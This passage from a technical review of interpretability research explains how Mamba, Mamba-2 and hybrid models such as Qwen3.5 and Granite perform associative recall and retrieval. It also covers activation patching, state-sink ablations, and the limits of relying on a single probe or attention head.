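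Based alternates short-convolution layers with linear-attention layers. DeltaNet is the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet. Hyena, BaseConv and H3 are earlier alternatives to attention. BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task, so the patch had almost nothing to restore, and their rows provide little evidence about mechanism.

Among the models that learned the task, Attention and Based recover completely at the value and not at all elsewhere, while Mamba and DeltaNet recover only at the query. Based and Mamba score only eight points apart on the intact text, which gives no indication that they work differently.

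Tests on single-layer models confirmed the result. Attention and Based failed the task with one layer, as expected if they need two steps. Mamba answered 96% of questions correctly with one layer and 91% with two.

Even models with the same architecture can do the lookup in different layers. A smaller Mamba, with 32 numbers per token, did it in the second layer instead of the first. A mechanism found in one trained model may therefore be in a different layer in another model of the same design.

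### The division of labour inside a Mamba layer

Direct retrieval shows which layer performs the recall but not how. Arora and colleagues suspected that the short convolution was responsible. They corrupted the key again, this time restoring the convolution's output at one position inside the layer.

In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key, which is F in the example. A four-token convolution at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so the layer can write both C and 3 to its state there. The recurrence then only has to retrieve that pair when C appears again.

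The paper concludes that Mamba performs induction within one layer, because linking and retrieval are still separate steps. Whether this counts as induction depends on the definition, but for someone inspecting the model, it matters more that both steps happen between one reading of the residual stream and the next.

In the small models from *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, the link was at the value instead, probably because their convolution covers only two tokens and can't reach from C to F.

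The same study explains the retrieval step. It leaves out gating and forgetting, so the recurrent state is a sum with one term per pair, where kₙ is the vector for a key and vₙ the vector for its value:

H = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Reading the state with a query q gives

H q = v₁(k₁ᵀq) + v₂(k₂ᵀq) + …

Suppose the matching key has a product of 1 with the query and the other 31 keys have products of about 0.1. The output is then the right value plus the 31 wrong values, each multiplied by about 0.1. If all the values have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the wrong ones add up to a length of about 0.1 × √31, or 0.56. The right value is still larger than this noise, but every additional pair adds more. To keep recall reliable, the state size multiplied by the embedding size has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

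The state of a trained model looks like random numbers, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary revealed the table of keys and values. This is encouraging for tools that read the recurrent state, though the models were tiny and the researchers knew exactly what to look for.

### Is the convolution necessary?

Arora and colleagues trained Mamba models with narrower convolutions. A width of two was enough for recall, but the models failed with a width of one or no convolution. A one-layer model fails in these cases because what it writes to its state at each token depends only on that token, so the state records C and 3 without recording that they belong together.

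*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* reports that removing the convolution from its one-layer model lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.06. Each text contained 16 pairs, and a model would score 0.06 by picking at random among the 16 values in the text.

Okpekpe and Orvieto found the opposite. Their one-layer Mamba scored 98% without its convolution and 99% with it. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. In their tests, Mamba scored close to zero with most learning rates, which set the size of each training adjustment, and close to perfectly with a few. Arora and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates, but they could have missed the few that work. They also trained for only 16 passes through the data, while Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50. Okpekpe and Orvieto credit the recurrence for their result, but they don't show how it links a key to its value without the convolution.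 The failures are therefore good evidence that Mamba normally relies on its convolution for this task, but they don't show that it can't learn the task another way.

The convolution can replace the first attention head in a Transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer attention model scored 2%, and adding a short convolution to either the keys or the values raised this to 99%. Adding it only to the queries made no difference. This makes sense because the model has to link the two items in each stored pair, while the query needs no information about its neighbours.

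### When the key and the value are not neighbours

A short convolution suits associative recall because the value always comes directly after the key. In natural language, related words rarely have such fixed spacing. A reader who learns that John had chicken and Mary had pork can say who ate the chicken, no matter how many words separate the name from the food.

Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder task, Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates each text as a tree, and the model must name the parent of a given token. The parent may be the next token or several tokens away. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size. Most architectures used the same mechanism as before.

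Mamba could also learn this task without its convolution. The largest such model scored 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Patching showed that Mamba used a different method without the convolution, because restoring the value now brought back most of the performance. Its first layer attached the key to the value and its second layer retrieved the pair, much as in a Transformer, but both layers did this through recurrence.

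The paper argues that a fixed, narrow window is poorly suited to variable distances. That explains why the convolution matters less for trees, but not why the same two-layer models failed to learn this method for ordinary recall, which looks like a simpler task. The tree task may be easier to start learning because it has only 20 different tokens and some pairs are more common than others. A model can do fairly well by memorising common pairs before it has learned to look anything up.

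Memorisation contributed to the scores. When the researchers kept 20% of the possible question-and-answer pairs out of training, every architecture did much worse on those pairs. The largest attention model scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on new ones. The patching results were largely the same for both, so the models were mostly using the same mechanism on the new pairs, but less reliably.

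### What a search for induction heads would miss

Activation patching could be applied to all seven architectures without changing its logic. The first experiments, which patched only between layers, were enough to show that Mamba lacked Transformer-style induction, but finding the mechanism Mamba used instead required a second round of patching inside the layer.

A tool built for Transformers would probably have done worse. Researchers often detect induction heads by measuring the attention weight from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, which in the example is the weight from the final C to 3. They could compute the same score from Mamba's hidden attention matrix, but most of these models store the pair at F, one position later. The score could therefore be low in a model that answers nine out of ten questions correctly, and an evaluator would be wrong to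 conclude from it that the model can't copy from its context.

### The indirect-object circuit in a pretrained Mamba

An earlier study, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), used patching on a 370-million-parameter Mamba trained on ordinary text. The model has 48 layers, numbered from 0. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas", and it was right on about 96% of such prompts.

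Researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 small, a Transformer, handles a two-name version of the task. As *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises it, "name-mover" heads produce the right name and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not use these findings as a guide when they searched for Mamba's circuit.

They changed one name in the prompt so that the right answer changed too, then copied activations from the altered prompt into the original. They measured the effect much as Sen Sharma and colleagues did when tracing facts, but used the difference between the model's scores for the original and new answers instead of a single probability.

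Layers 0 and 39 stood out. To find out which layers carry information between tokens, the researchers blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set of restored layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so layer 0 is important mainly for processing each token in place. Removing a layer's output would not have distinguished between these two roles.

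Patching the parts of the convolution separately showed that layer 39 moves each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it. Arora and colleagues later identified the same component in their small models. Its purpose in layer 39 is less clear, because the token after a name is often only a comma or "and", and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave the question open.

They could also control the answer by editing the input to the recurrence. At the position after a name, they subtracted that name's average activation and added another name's average. The model then favoured the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages taken from the first three names in the prompt were interchangeable, but these averages worked much less well for the two names in the second sentence. The model evidently represents a repeated name differently from a new one, so some earlier layer must already have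 compared the names.

Two automated methods for finding circuits also ran on Mamba. Both treat the network as a graph in which each layer's output feeds every later layer, and they test a connection from layer i to layer j by changing only what j receives from i:

new input_j = input_j − output_i + altered output_i

Mamba's residual stream makes this subtraction possible. One of the methods, ACDC, found a reduced circuit that answered 88% of new prompts correctly, and it independently identified the shift in layer 39. The methods don't show what each connection does, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out the role of layer 15 or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a word.

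### Do the results for small models extend to large ones?

The evidence is mixed. The shift in layer 39 shows that a convolution can move task-relevant information in a model trained on real text. But *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports a mechanism much closer to a Transformer's in larger pretrained models. The paper examines how Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model, answer multiple-choice questions. In all three, one layer gathers the information from each answer option into that option's last token, and a later layer uses these summaries to choose a letter.

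In a shortened Falcon-Mamba, keeping four channels in the last two layers was enough for 52% accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. Llamba is weaker evidence that architectures converge because, unlike Falcon-Mamba, it was trained to imitate a Transformer (Llama) layer by layer.

Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to the difference between shallow models on synthetic tasks and pretrained models on natural ones. Token distance may also contribute. A key and its value fit easily within the four tokens that a convolution covers, but an answer option is often longer, so one layer's convolution can't gather it. If so, a single pretrained Mamba could use its convolution for close pairs and a two-layer mechanism for distant ones, and a search for Transformer-style heads would find only the two-layer mechanism.

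The limit on capacity seems to extend more readily to pretrained models. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* tested pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random letter strings paired with numbers. Every model's accuracy fell as the lists grew longer. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones did not rank in order of size. These results match the prediction qualitatively, but the test measured only outputs, and many different mechanisms could produce the same decline.

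## Finding the heads behind the state sink in Mamba-2

Activation patching can locate a mechanism, but it takes many runs, so researchers often use a shortcut. They measure which units respond most strongly to some feature of the text and assume that those units handle it. Jiang and Zhang tested this shortcut on the state sink, the unusually large step size Δ that Mamba gives to boundary tokens such as the first token of a text or a newline. The shortcut worked fairly well in Mamba-1 but much less well in Mamba-2.

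### A sink without a softmax

Softmax attention weights must add up to one, and the attention sink absorbs the surplus. Mamba's step sizes don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the state sink must have another cause.

When Gu and Dao introduced Mamba, they noted that a large step size (Δ) can keep two unrelated documents separate when one directly follows the other, because it discards most of the old state. This explains a large Δ at a newline better than one at the first token, where the state is still empty and a large Δ only strengthens the token's own write.

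*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports that Δ also peaks at sentence boundaries and helps predict how long people spend reading each word. No one has yet explained how the model learns to produce these peaks.

### Labelling units by their step size

Jiang and Zhang labelled channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2. For each unit they recorded u, the number that the layer converts into a step size:

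Δ = ln(1 + eᵘ)

Using 30 Wikipedia documents, they averaged each unit's u separately for several classes of token, including first tokens, newlines and punctuation. They then subtracted the unit's average on ordinary tokens from each class average. A unit responds to a class if the difference is more than 0.5. Units that respond only to first tokens are first-token specialists, and units that respond to exactly two classes are dual units.

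The threshold of 0.5 applies to a difference in average u, but they justify it by noting that u = 0.5 itself gives a step size of about 0.97, which counts as "on". A unit whose average rises from −5 to −4.5 would just reach the threshold, although its step size would only grow from about 0.007 to 0.011. Some specialists may therefore have small step sizes even at first tokens.

In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, 29% of channels were specialists. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, only 254 of 5,120 heads were (5%), while 35% were dual.

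### The ablation grid

To test whether the specialists matter, Jiang and Zhang planned a grid of experiments and recorded their main predictions before running it. The grid crossed four Mamba models, six interventions, seven sets of units, six ranges of layers, four tasks and three random seeds, giving 12,096 combinations. They ran half of these and postponed two of the tasks.

The outcome measure is the rise in the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat means this probability typically falls to about 37% of its earlier value. The researchers measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the start of a text, and separately wherever the next token was a newline. They subtracted the rise caused by ablating the same number of randomly chosen units, since removing any part of a network tends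 to do some damage.

The specialists clearly mattered in Mamba-1. Zeroing their gates in every layer raised the start-of-text loss by 3.76 nats more than the random control did in the 130-million-parameter model, and by 2.13 nats more in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. On text from the Pile, a more varied collection, the figures were 3.76 and 1.64.

For comparison, they ran a similar test on four Pythia Transformers, labelling every head that gave the first token more than 10% of its attention. Ablating these heads raised the loss on the Wikipedia text by between 0.59 and 2.22 nats more than ablating random ones. The label therefore finds important heads in Transformers too, but in some later layers it covers up to 97% of the heads, so it hardly narrows the search there.

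### A second set of heads

Specialist heads in Mamba-2 also did more damage than random ones. Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set of 254 heads by taking the most active ones, and compared the two sets using the Jaccard index. This is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = 13 / (254 + 254 − 13) = 13 / 495 ≈ 0.03

The score ranges from 0 for sets with no heads in common to 1 for identical sets. Two random sets of 254 heads from this model would also share about 13, so the most active heads overlap with the specialists no more than expected by chance. Yet ablating the most active heads did at least as much damage as ablating the specialists.

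To test whether the 13 shared heads caused the whole effect, the researchers ablated those heads alone, then each set without them. The table shows the rise in loss beyond the random control, in nats. The two sets in the 1.3-billion-parameter model have 251 heads each and share 11.

| Model and tokens | Specialists | Most active | Shared only | Specialists without shared | Most active without shared |
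|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that the localisation is not unique, because in every row at least one set still does damage without the shared heads. But only the last row shows two separate sets that each do damage. In the smaller model, the specialists without the shared heads did less damage than random heads, so the label was mostly applied to the wrong heads. At the start of text in the larger model, the most active set had no clear effect without the 13 shared heads.

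The table is therefore strong evidence that the label misses important heads, but weaker evidence that the model has two alternative circuits. Removing either set hurts even though most of the other remains, so neither fully replaces the other. The two sets could be parts of one larger mechanism.

Similar responses to boundary tokens were also a poor guide. The cosine similarity between the dual heads' responses to first tokens and to newlines was 0.89 to 0.90, but it was 0.82 to 0.86 for random heads matched for number and depth. On newlines in the larger model, ablating the dual heads raised the loss by 5.79 nats less than ablating random heads, while ablating the specialists raised it by 7.42 nats more. This contrast nearly disappeared on the Pile, where ablating the dual heads raised the loss by 0.53 nats more than ablating random heads, and ablating the specialists by 1.57 nats more.

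### Changing the step size or silencing the output

If the specialists matter because of their step sizes, changing those step sizes should cause much of the same damage as removing the heads. Jiang and Zhang tested this on the specialists alone. The table shows the rise in start-of-text loss in nats, this time without subtracting a random control.

| Model | Δ zeroed | Δ set to its median | Output suppressed |
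|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

On newlines, suppressing the output raised the loss by 3.74 and 7.32 nats in the two Mamba-2 models. Across both kinds of token, changing Δ in Mamba-2 changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. The heads affect the loss, but the variation in Δ used to identify them accounts for very little of that effect.

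Mamba-1 looks different in the first column mainly because the intervention is different. The Mamba-1 intervention set the whole step size to zero, so the retention factor is 1, the write is zero and the recurrence skips every token. The Mamba-2 intervention zeroed only the input-dependent part and left a learned constant, so the head kept writing at a typical rate. In the milder test in the median column, Mamba-1 also shows a much smaller effect than when the output is suppressed. On this evidence, the architectures differ less than the first column suggests.

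The comparison in Mamba-2 is also uneven because both changes to Δ leave it at an ordinary value, while suppressing the output removes it entirely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen Transformer lowered its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the same 12 neurons their values from other questions also changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly constant, and the model depended on that constant rather than on anything about the particular city. The same could be true of the Mamba-2 heads, so it would be fairer to replace their outputs with average outputs from other texts.

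Jiang and Zhang added both this test and the comparison of the two head sets while revising the paper, so neither was part of the original plan.

### The effect on retrieval

The specialists also matter far from the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a 1,024-token passage and asked for it, with 10 trials at each of three depths. A trial counted as a success if the average loss on the answer's tokens stayed below 3.0. Both large models succeeded in all 30 trials. They succeeded in none with the specialists ablated, but again in all 30 with a random set of the same size ablated.

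A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. This is a lenient threshold, but the drop doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, because the average loss in Mamba-2 rose from 0.03 to 9.70.

In a harder control, the researchers ablated non-specialists chosen, layer by layer, for the size of their response across all tokens. Mamba-2 still succeeded in every trial at this length, so its specialists do something that other highly responsive heads do not. Mamba-1 failed every trial, so its retrieval also depends on channels other than its specialists, even though Mamba-1 is the model in which the specialist label seemed to work.

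### Sink measures that disagree

Ablating the state sink first requires deciding which units belong to it. Jiang and Zhang compared their labels with four other measures: the size of outliers in the layer's input, how long information persists in the state, how often u exceeds 0.7, and the decay rate stored in A. They predicted that at least three of the four would agree with the labels, with a Jaccard index above 0.4 for the top 10% of units.

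The prediction failed in all seven models Jiang and Zhang checked. They report an overall overlap of 0.07 to 0.15, when two random sets of that size would score about 0.05. Their detailed results for Mamba-2 show that the measure that also uses the step size overlapped with the labels by only about 0.03 to 0.07, roughly what chance would give. That measure counts large values at any token, while the labels are based on a rise at first tokens compared with ordinary ones. Two studies of "the state sink" could therefore examine almost entirely different units even if neither made a mistake.

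### A first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba

Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, looked for a sink in the hidden attention matrix instead. They began with a theory of how token vectors change with depth. In their simplified Mamba, every vector has length one and depth is a continuous variable. The first token has nothing before it to draw on, so in the simplest case its vector stays fixed. If f is the cosine similarity between the second token and the first, then

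f′ = a g (1 − f²)

Here a is positive, and g measures how well the second token's reading of the state matches what the first token wrote. If g starts positive, it stays positive, so f rises towards 1 and the second token turns towards the first. They prove that, from almost any starting point, every later token ends up pointing in either the same direction as the first token or the opposite direction. The proof assumes that all channels share one step size and one decay rate, and leaves out the convolution and the gate. A similar result holds for Transformers whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the attraction comes from the order of processing, not from anything specific to Mamba.

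But this doesn't fully explain a sink. If all the vectors became identical, every token would write to the state equally strongly, and its hidden attention weight would depend only on how much the state had decayed since that token. The first token, as the oldest, would then have the smallest weight.

Nguyen and colleagues measured sinks more directly in Falcon-Mamba-7B, using 200 sampled channels per layer and 170 texts of 16 tokens each. They counted a channel as having a sink if its average hidden attention to the first token exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels rose with depth, and the first token scored higher than any other position.

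The 0.3 threshold comes from work on softmax weights, where it means 30% of a fixed total. Hidden attention has no fixed total, so a channel can pass because all its entries are large. The comparison between positions is more convincing, because forgetting should put the first token at a disadvantage. But sixteen tokens is a very short sequence, and a channel with a retention factor of 0.9 would still hold about 21% of the first token's write at the end.

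These results neither confirm nor contradict Jiang and Zhang's, because the two papers measure different quantities. Δ at the first token describes how strongly that token enters the state. The hidden attention weight also depends on how much survives the later tokens and on how the layer reads it out. Take two invented heads with A = −1 and identical B and C:

| Head | Δ at first token | Δ at each later token | Weight of token 1 at token 16 |
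|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 × e^−7.5 ≈ 0.001 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 × e^−0.3 ≈ 0.30 |

Head A has a strong state sink, but by the sixteenth token its state no longer retains the first. Head B's output still depends heavily on the first token, even though its step size there is modest.

Nguyen and colleagues did not ablate anything, so a large weight in their maps may not matter to the output. Endy and colleagues' knockouts are a reason for caution, because cutting the path from the first token had little effect on factual recall in Mamba models, including Falcon-Mamba.

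### Whether the problem is specific to Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang suspect that the label fails in Mamba-2 because all the channels in a head share one Δ, so a single head has to handle several kinds of boundary and the work spreads over overlapping groups. They tested part of this idea by randomly grouping Mamba-1's channels, with up to 64 in each group. The share of specialists stayed at about 29%, far above Mamba-2's 5%, so coarser measurement alone doesn't explain the difference. This result fits their explanation, but the models also differ in head size, state size and training.

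Their further claim that the problem is absent from Mamba-1 and Pythia is less well supported. They report the two-set comparison only for Mamba-2, and the failed retrieval control shows that other sets of channels also matter in Mamba-1.

Non-unique localisation is probably not peculiar to Mamba-2, because it also appears in Transformers. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could identify the indirect object in a sentence, and penalised overlap with sets they had already found. Two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each scored 100% with every other connection switched off, yet they shared only 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.041). This is stronger evidence of alternative circuits than the Mamba-2 result, because each set could do the task by itself.

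Standard attribution methods also disagree with each other, even without a penalty on overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two of them to five Transformers and six tasks. The two methods' sets of heads and MLPs for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while one method's sets for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

### What to check before trusting one probe

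How much this matters depends on how an evaluator uses the probe. A probe used only for detection can get the right answer from any units that carry the information. But a claim that the flagged units produce a behaviour, or that disabling them will remove it, may be wrong.

Jiang and Zhang recommend choosing a second set of units by a different method, then ablating the units unique to each set, which takes two extra runs. If ablating the units found only by the second method does damage, the first set was incomplete. Comparing the overlap with chance is also worthwhile, since a Jaccard index of 0.03 means something different for sets that cover 5% of a model than for sets that cover half of it.

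The control set needs to be chosen as carefully as the probe. The Mamba-1 specialists looked special for retrieval when compared with random units, but not when compared with equally responsive ones. Li and Subramani suggest another control, ablating the units found for an unrelated task. With one of their methods, this lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points less than ablating the task's own units.

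An evaluator should change the quantity that the probe reads as well as removing the units, because the two interventions had very different results in Mamba-2. Replacing the units' outputs with values from other inputs can then show whether the model uses information specific to the text or only needs the units to be active.

Finally, the test should include a different kind of text from that used to choose the units. The specialist heads in the larger Mamba-2 mattered far more for predicting newlines on Wikipedia than on the Pile. Jiang and Zhang suggest that first tokens and newlines regularly occur together in the Wikipedia text, so these heads may have learned to link the two.

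## Retrieval in hybrid models with few attention layers

Only the softmax layers in a hybrid keep every earlier token, so they are a natural place to look for retrieval. Several studies have traced retrieval to a small number of softmax heads. But a head retrieves whatever matches its query, and in Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H the recurrent layers largely determine that query.

### The heads that do the lookup

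Bick and colleagues found a two-step mechanism in Llama, Falcon-Mamba and Llamba that they call "gather-and-aggregate". Gather heads summarize each answer option, and a later aggregate head selects the matching summary.

A version of Llama-3.1-8B cut off after layer 17, with only one head kept in each of its last two layers, still scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling either head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing. The full model depends much less on the same two heads. On a lookup task with 20 pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 62% without the aggregate head and to 76% without the gather head. Cutting the model down had removed most of the alternatives to these heads, so the drop to guessing on MMLU applies to the reduced model and not to the full one.

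One experiment on the hybrid Zamba2-7B stopped the final token from drawing on earlier tokens through nine attention heads chosen for their importance to MMLU. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%. The size of the drop depended heavily on which heads were chosen. Disabling ten heads selected for their effect on the lookup task lowered MMLU only from 65.1% to 63.0%.

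In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used this idea to design a hybrid. They kept 10 of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B, replaced the rest with recurrent heads and trained the result to imitate the original. The hybrid's average score on five retrieval-heavy benchmarks was 95% of the original model's, compared with 49% when they kept no attention heads.

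In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) make the strongest claim, that retrieval "depends exclusively on self-attention layers". They disabled attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba while each model searched a text for a planted sentence. With every head disabled, accuracy was zero, even when the model was given the text and question twice. They report that 15% of the heads are enough for near-perfect retrieval, but they also report that Jamba's accuracy starts to decline once fewer than 27 of the 32 heads per layer remain.

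The Zamba2, RecurrentGemma and Jamba experiments all turned off attention heads and left the recurrent layers running. They are good evidence that retrieval needs softmax attention, but they can't rule out that it also needs the recurrent layers.

### Truncation, removal and transplant

Zeng and colleagues intervened on the recurrent layers instead. Each prompt lists eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood, carrot=red", and asks for the value of one key, such as mango. They also supply the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next word should be "wood". Every key and value is a single token.

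They treat each run of consecutive recurrent layers as a block, so Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three layers. Layer numbers start at 0.

Truncation discards every layer after a chosen depth and sends the residual stream straight to the final normalisation and unembedding. Zeng and colleagues took the highest-scoring of the eight dictionary values as the model's answer, then rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and the full model gives 1:

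score = (accuracy − 1/8) / (full accuracy − 1/8)

The retrieval score stayed at 0 until layer 19, a softmax attention layer, was kept, and then it jumped to 0.67. The paper calls this layer the reader. Performance on six knowledge and common-sense benchmarks improved much more gradually. With 24 of its 32 layers, the model reached 94% of its full retrieval score but only 47% of its full score on those benchmarks.

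Truncation is the same calculation as the logit lens, so it shows the first layer where the output matrix can decode the answer. An earlier layer could contain the answer in a form the matrix can't decode. Truncation also leaves every layer below the reader running, so it can't show what those layers contribute.

Removal sets the token-mixing output of one block to zero at every position but keeps the block's MLPs. It tests whether the model still works without that output. Transplant uses two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. It copies a block's output at the final token of one prompt (the donor) into the other. If the model then gives the donor's answer, that output is enough to determine which entry the model retrieves.

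| Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy | Reader's attention to the right entry | Donor's answer after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| First block (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block before the reader (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The middle two columns show the results of removing each block. Zeng and colleagues call the first block Encode and the block before the reader Address. Removing the Address block didn't change the answers in this prompt format, but it roughly halved the model's preference for the right value over an alternative, from 23.8 to 11.6 in logits (the scores before the final softmax). In two other prompt formats, accuracy after removal was 100% and 76%, and transplants succeeded in 97% and 98% of cases.

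Removing the first block destroyed retrieval, but when the researchers replaced it with a linear map that processes each token separately, retrieval accuracy returned to 1.00. For this task, then, the block is needed to change the tokens into a form that later layers can use, not to move information between tokens. It does other work too, because the replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7. Someone who ran only the removal test would have concluded that the first block controls retrieval and that the Address block is irrelevant.

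### How the recurrent layers build the query

The reader compares a query from the final token with a key from each dictionary token. Zeng and colleagues computed the query and keys with and without the Address block, then recombined them to find out which the block affects. They measured selectivity, the log of the attention on the correct entry minus the average log attention on the other entries.

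The Address block mainly shapes the query. In the intact model, selectivity was 5.45, meaning the right entry received about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. With a query computed without the block, selectivity fell to 1.36 (about 4 times), and the right entry received the most attention on only about half of the prompts. With keys computed without the block, selectivity was still 4.80 (about 120 times), and the right entry always received the most attention.

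The information about which key to look up comes from the Address block's recurrent state. Copying the donor's state into all three Address layers just before the final token, then letting the model process its own final token, produced the donor's answer in 99% of cases. Copying the states of the first block or of the block just before the Address block had no effect. Copying the donor's input to the Address block at the final token also had no effect, so a tool that examines only the residual stream at that point could miss what determines the answer.

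In these prompts, the key appears only a few tokens before the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how far the state can carry it. A dictionary of single-token words is also much more regular than a real document.

*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that the query is important. Fine-tuning on worked solutions to mathematics problems reduced one 9-billion-parameter hybrid's accuracy at finding a planted fact in 256,000 tokens from 67.2% to 9.4%. In a 5-billion-parameter hybrid, restoring only the matrices that compute queries and keys in the softmax layers raised accuracy on a harder version of the test from 65.4% to 76.4%. Both matrices were restored together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the query from that of the keys.

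Zeng and colleagues' findings are compatible with the gather-and-aggregate account. Their reader acts as an aggregate head, and the Address block supplies its query, whose source the earlier account left unexplained. Zeng and colleagues also compare the Encode block to a gather head, but the comparison is weak because a map that moves no information between tokens can replace the block in this task. It remains unclear which layers attach each key to its value, the step that Mamba's short convolution performed in the toy recall models.

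### Why one head's attention can mislead

When Zeng and colleagues removed the Address block, the reader gave the right entry only 6% of its attention, yet the model still answered correctly because two later softmax layers, 23 and 27, found the value. According to Zeng and colleagues, the recurrent blocks after the Address block carry a weaker signal of which key the question is about, which is enough when the stronger signal is missing. An auditor who watched only layer 19 would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using the entry.

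The opposite mistake is possible in the 7-billion-parameter Granite model, which has readers at layers 25 and 35. Transplanting the block before layer 25 moved that reader's attention to the donor's entry (0.80). However, the model gave the donor's answer only 3–6% of the time, because layer 35 still used the original query. Transplanting the blocks before both readers redirected 90–100% of answers.

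An audit should therefore cover all the readers and also check the model's answer. Attention Tracker averaged over 19 heads in its test on a Qwen3.6 hybrid, so it should be less vulnerable to this problem than a tool that relies on one head.

### Moving a Qwen block into Granite

Zeng and colleagues also replaced one model's Address block with the other's, although Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Granite-4.0-H uses Mamba-2. They left both models' weights unchanged but fitted linear maps to translate between the two residual streams. The table gives the receiving model's retrieval accuracy.

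| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear map alone | Donor block without token mixing | Complete donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

For the third row, the researchers replaced both of Granite's Address blocks with the Qwen block. For the last row, they measured Qwen's accuracy right after layer 19, so that later readers couldn't compensate. The intact model scores 0.75 at that point, so this transfer only partly succeeded.

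Flexible linear maps can make two models look more alike than they are, as Bosco and Srinivasan found with random Llama directions. That is unlikely to explain these results, because the linear map alone never scored above 0.30. The controls show that the receiving model needs the donor's token mixing. But no control inserted one of the donor's other recurrent blocks, so they don't show that only the Address block would work.

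### Larger models use several blocks

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant experiments on six sizes of Qwen3.5. In models with several Address blocks, they removed or transplanted all the blocks together.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
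| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The 0.92 for the 9-billion-parameter model matches the average over the three prompt formats.

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block guides three readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, the query no longer passes from one reader to the next in this way, and different blocks guide different readers, so no single block can redirect the answer. A one-block test developed on the 9-billion-parameter model would therefore give a null result on the 27-billion-parameter model, even though the recurrent layers still determine what the model retrieves.

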